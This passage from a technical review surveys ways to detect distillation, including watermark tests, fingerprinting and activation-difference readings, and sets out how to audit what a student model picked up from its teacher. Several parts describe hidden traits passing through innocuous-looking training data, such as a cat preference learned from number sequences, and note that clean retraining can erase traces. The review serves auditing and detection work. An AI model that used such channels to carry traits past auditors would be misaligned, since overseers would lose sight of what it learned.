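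The test gives false alarms if it counts phrases the model repeats from its prompt, which models often do, because the prompts contain watermarked text. When Sander and colleagues counted these repeats, a model that had never trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded the repeats, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

The trace also fades with further training. After a second round of training on human-written conversations, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, likewise found that students lose a learned watermark when they train further on normal text. Detection also depends on the language of the text being tested. A student trained on watermarked English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ on English text but between 10⁻⁷·⁸ and 10⁻²·¹ in four other languages,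 and the weakest of those results would not be convincing on its own.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to make the trace easier for a student to learn. Their teacher consults a small proxy model that stands in for the unknown student, and changes the logit of each token in proportion to

q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for any other

where q is the proxy's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives 0.6 to one green token, 0.1 to another and 0.3 to a token that isn't green. L is then 0.7, and the changes are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. An ordinary watermark would raise both green tokens equally. This one favours the token that the student is already likely to write, which is where a nudge does most to change its behaviour.

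In their most realistic test, with access only to the student's text and a proxy of a different design, Xu and colleagues detected 55% of students with no false alarms in 100 trials, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. With only 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. The fingerprint also harms the teacher, which solved 67% of school maths problems at the strength used in this test, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Xu and colleagues expect an owner to switch the fingerprint on only for suspicious customers.

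Companies that don't want to degrade their answers can use watermarks that leave the teacher's overall probabilities unchanged. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. To look for the trace of such a watermark in a suspected student, Chang and colleagues take a small model of their own and calculate how its weights would have to change for it to write the suspect's answers. They do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under many decoy keys that the teacher never used in service. Then they remove the directions of change that ordinary models have in common, and rank the keys by how closely each one's direction matches the suspect's. If the real key ranks above all 999 decoys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

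They tested this on 1,200 students trained on the maths reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter teacher, allowing one false alarm in a thousand. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, they detected 79% of students, compared with 29% for the test by Sander and colleagues. When it depended on three preceding tokens, they detected 45%, compared with 1.3%. Compressing the student or training it with reinforcement learning didn't hide the trace, though further training on clean text could.

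### Tests that need no watermark

Without a watermark, a tester has to judge whether the suspect resembles the teacher more than an independent model would, because some resemblance proves little. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compared a teacher's answers with a student's before and after distillation, and showed that distillation made the two models harder, but not impossible, to tell apart.

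To find out how much resemblance to a teacher is suspicious, Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 100 comparison models on questions from the suspect model's training data. They distilled 50 from the teacher's written reasoning and trained the other 50 independently, on reference answers. Chen and Du then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily on a single question, but the totals over 500 questions separated every distilled model from every independent one.

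With 50 independent models, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02. The tester also needs logs that show which questions the suspect's developer sent to the teacher, and has to guess the suspect's training procedure. None of the independent models had learned from a different teacher. A student of another model that also writes out its reasoning might resemble the teacher more than the independent models did, and the test could wrongly flag it.

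*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates, using the student's weights but no logs. The method generates images that the student classifies with confidence, runs every candidate on them, and picks the one whose probabilities are closest to the student's. With 100 images, it picked the right teacher from four candidates 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, and from three candidates 75% of the time on ImageNet.

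This procedure always picks a teacher from the list, even if the real one isn't on it. It also became unreliable when less than half of the training loss came from the teacher. Shi and colleagues tested a yes-or-no version on text-to-image models and classified 86% of 30 pairs correctly. Twenty of the pairs were unrelated, so always answering "no" would have scored 67%. They leave language models to future work.

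| Test | What the tester needs | Access to the suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | The watermark key | Output probabilities | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked training text |
| Sander and colleagues | The watermark key | Text only | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% |
| Xu and colleagues | The key, and a less accurate teacher | Text only | 55% of students, no false alarms in 100 |
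| Chang and colleagues | The key, and teacher text under many decoy keys | Text only | 45% to 79% of students, one false alarm in 1,000 |
| Chen and Du | Query logs, and 100 comparison models | Next-token predictions | All students, at p of about 0.02 |
| Shi and colleagues | Access to every candidate teacher | Weights | Right teacher 75% to 87% of the time, image classifiers only |

None of these tests measures what the student gained. When Sander and colleagues trained a student entirely on watermarked text, its average score on four benchmarks of facts, maths and programming stayed at 15.7, though its MMLU score rose by 2.6 points. The watermark was still clearly detectable, because it is a pattern of word choice that can pass to a student whatever the text is about.

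### Looking for what the student learned

To find out what passed from teacher to student, a developer has to test more than a few subjects outside the task. Wang lists properties that may not show up in a headline score, including how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how it treats minority groups, whether it leaks private training data, and which requests it refuses. In one example, researchers tested small models distilled to work with computer code. They rewrote programs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, then checked whether student and teacher still behaved alike. In up to 62% of cases, they found disagreements that an accuracy score had missed.

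Wang proposes that developers publish a statement of what a student was meant to preserve, what it lost, and why the loss is acceptable. The proposal covers only losses, but the same list of properties would also work for unexpected gains.

To interpret the student's scores, the developer needs its scores before distillation, the scores of a control student distilled from a teacher without the knowledge, and repeated training runs with different random seeds to show how much the scores vary by chance. Sampling many answers per question can reveal knowledge that rarely surfaces, but only if the questions are open-ended. On a four-option question, a student guessing at random will almost certainly pick the right answer within a few dozen attempts.

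The clean teacher is often the hardest part to get. For example, nobody has a copy of a leading commercial model that lacks only its knowledge of chemistry. Planted markers avoid this problem. The developer invents some facts, trains a copy of the teacher on them, and distils one student from the copy and another from the original. The original is an almost perfect clean teacher because it differs from the copy only in the planted facts and the short training that added them.

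Markers are also very sensitive. Suppose the developer invents 100 chemical compounds and gives each a random four-digit catalogue number. A student that hasn't learned the numbers will guess each one correctly one time in 10,000, so it would get two or more of the 100 right by luck only about once in 20,000 tests. However, isolated facts added late in training may not transfer in the same way as knowledge the teacher has used for a long time. In Tang and Yang's experiments, a skill passed far more easily than facts under the reverse KL, so a developer who uses that loss should plant a small procedure as well as a list of numbers.

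### Reading the change in activations

All these tests depend on asking the right question. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead compare the model's internal activations before and after training, which doesn't require choosing a subject first. They run 10,000 random web texts through both versions of the model and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text. For each token position, they average the difference between the two versions across all the texts. The resulting vectors represent what training changed in the model's processing of text unrelated to the training data.

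Researchers read each vector in two ways. Inserting it into a neutral prompt shows which tokens the model now associates with it. Adding an amplified copy of it while the model answers ordinary questions pushes the answers toward the subject the model was trained on. With the vector added, a model trained on false baking advice began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

The researchers gave these readings to another language model, GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. It identified the general subject for 91% of them, asking the models at most five questions. A version that could only chat with the models identified 39%, using 50 questions. For finer details, the success rates were 30% and 1%, respectively.

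One of the 33 models was a student from the subliminal-learning experiments that had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences. Its training data contained no words, yet "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten tokens most closely associated with its vector. GPT-5 identified the preference without querying the student.

The traces are strongest in models with a very narrow training set, and training for general conversation left little or none. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of ordinary web text into the training data for models with planted false facts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the subject of those facts. Minder and colleagues think the vector reflects overfitting, since it encodes something that every training example has in common. In a translation student, that would probably be translation, which could easily hide a small gain in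 chemistry. Subtracting the activations of a clean teacher's student, instead of those of the original model, should cancel most of what the task contributes, though this has not been tried.

### An audit of a translation student

Suppose a developer distils a small model to translate German news into English, using a teacher that is also good at chemistry, and wants to know whether the student picked up any of the chemistry. The developer needs two students that start from the same weights and train on the same German articles. One learns from the full teacher and the other from a clean teacher, such as a version that never trained on chemistry texts. All four models then take the same four-option chemistry test. The table shows invented scores.

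| Model | Chemistry score |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 26% |
| Student of the clean teacher | 26% |
| Student of the full teacher | 29% |
| Full teacher | 70% |

Both students should also take a translation test, because the comparison is unfair if one learned the task better than the other. If they translate equally well, the full teacher accounts for 3 points of the 44-point gap, or 7%. The next step is to check whether those 3 points could be due to chance.

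A score p on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the two students' errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((0.26 × 0.74 + 0.29 × 0.71) / n) = 0.631 / √n

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table shows how often an audit would find a significant difference if the true gain were 3 points.

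| Questions | Standard error | 3 points in standard errors | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (the size of GPQA Diamond) | 4.5 points | 0.7 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 1.5 | 32% |
| 1,700 | 1.5 points | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3,470 | 1.1 points | 2.8 | 80% |

The developer needs about 3,500 questions to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point gain, which is why the small GPQA leads in the number-sequence experiments were inconclusive.

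The developer can use fewer questions by comparing the two students' results on each question. The students started from the same weights, so they will often get the same questions right. If only one of them is right on 20% of questions, instead of the 40% expected if their results were independent, about 1,730 questions are enough.

Adding more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose the random seed alone shifts a student's true accuracy by about 2 points. With one run per teacher, that adds an error of 2.8 points to the difference, so a 3-point gain could again be due to chance. Ten runs per teacher reduce the error from seeds to 0.9 points. Combined with the 1.1 points from using 3,470 questions, the total error is about 1.4 points, and a 3-point gain is a little over two standard errors. A 2-point shift isn't a pessimistic guess, since the three students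 of Dang and colleagues' deletion-prone teacher differed by far more.

Testing many subjects also makes false positives likely. If the developer tests 20 subjects and nothing has leaked, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Requiring stronger evidence for each subject would fix this, but would take about 6,600 questions per subject. It is more efficient to use the battery to pick out suspicious subjects, then test those again with new questions and new training runs.

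### What a low score leaves open

A student that scores well above its control on chemistry knows at least enough chemistry to answer the questions. A low score has many more possible causes. The student may not know the answer, may have lost the habit of answering in the right format, as Fu and colleagues' maths students probably had, or may refuse to answer. It may also show what it learned mainly when the prompt looks like its training prompts, as Nief and colleagues' wolf-naming student did, so the auditor should test with and without the training prompt.

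Even a perfectly run test has limited precision. If the two translation students tied on 3,470 questions, the true difference could still be about 2 points in either direction, which is 5% of the gap to the teacher. The auditor may be able to separate them with a relearning test, which means giving both the same short course in chemistry and comparing how fast they improve.

A negative provenance test is also weaker evidence than a positive one. Xu and colleagues' test missed 45% of the students, so a model that tests negative may still be a student. Chang and colleagues apply a negative result only to the subject they tested, because a student trained on the teacher's maths outputs might show no trace when it answers questions about law.

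Reading the training data is worth doing because it will catch a teacher that writes chemistry facts into its translations, but it can't replace testing the student. When a student learns from logits, the saved text doesn't include the probabilities it trained on. Sampled text can also hide a leak, as happened with the number sequences that trained the cat-loving student and with Dang and colleagues' harmless-looking plans.
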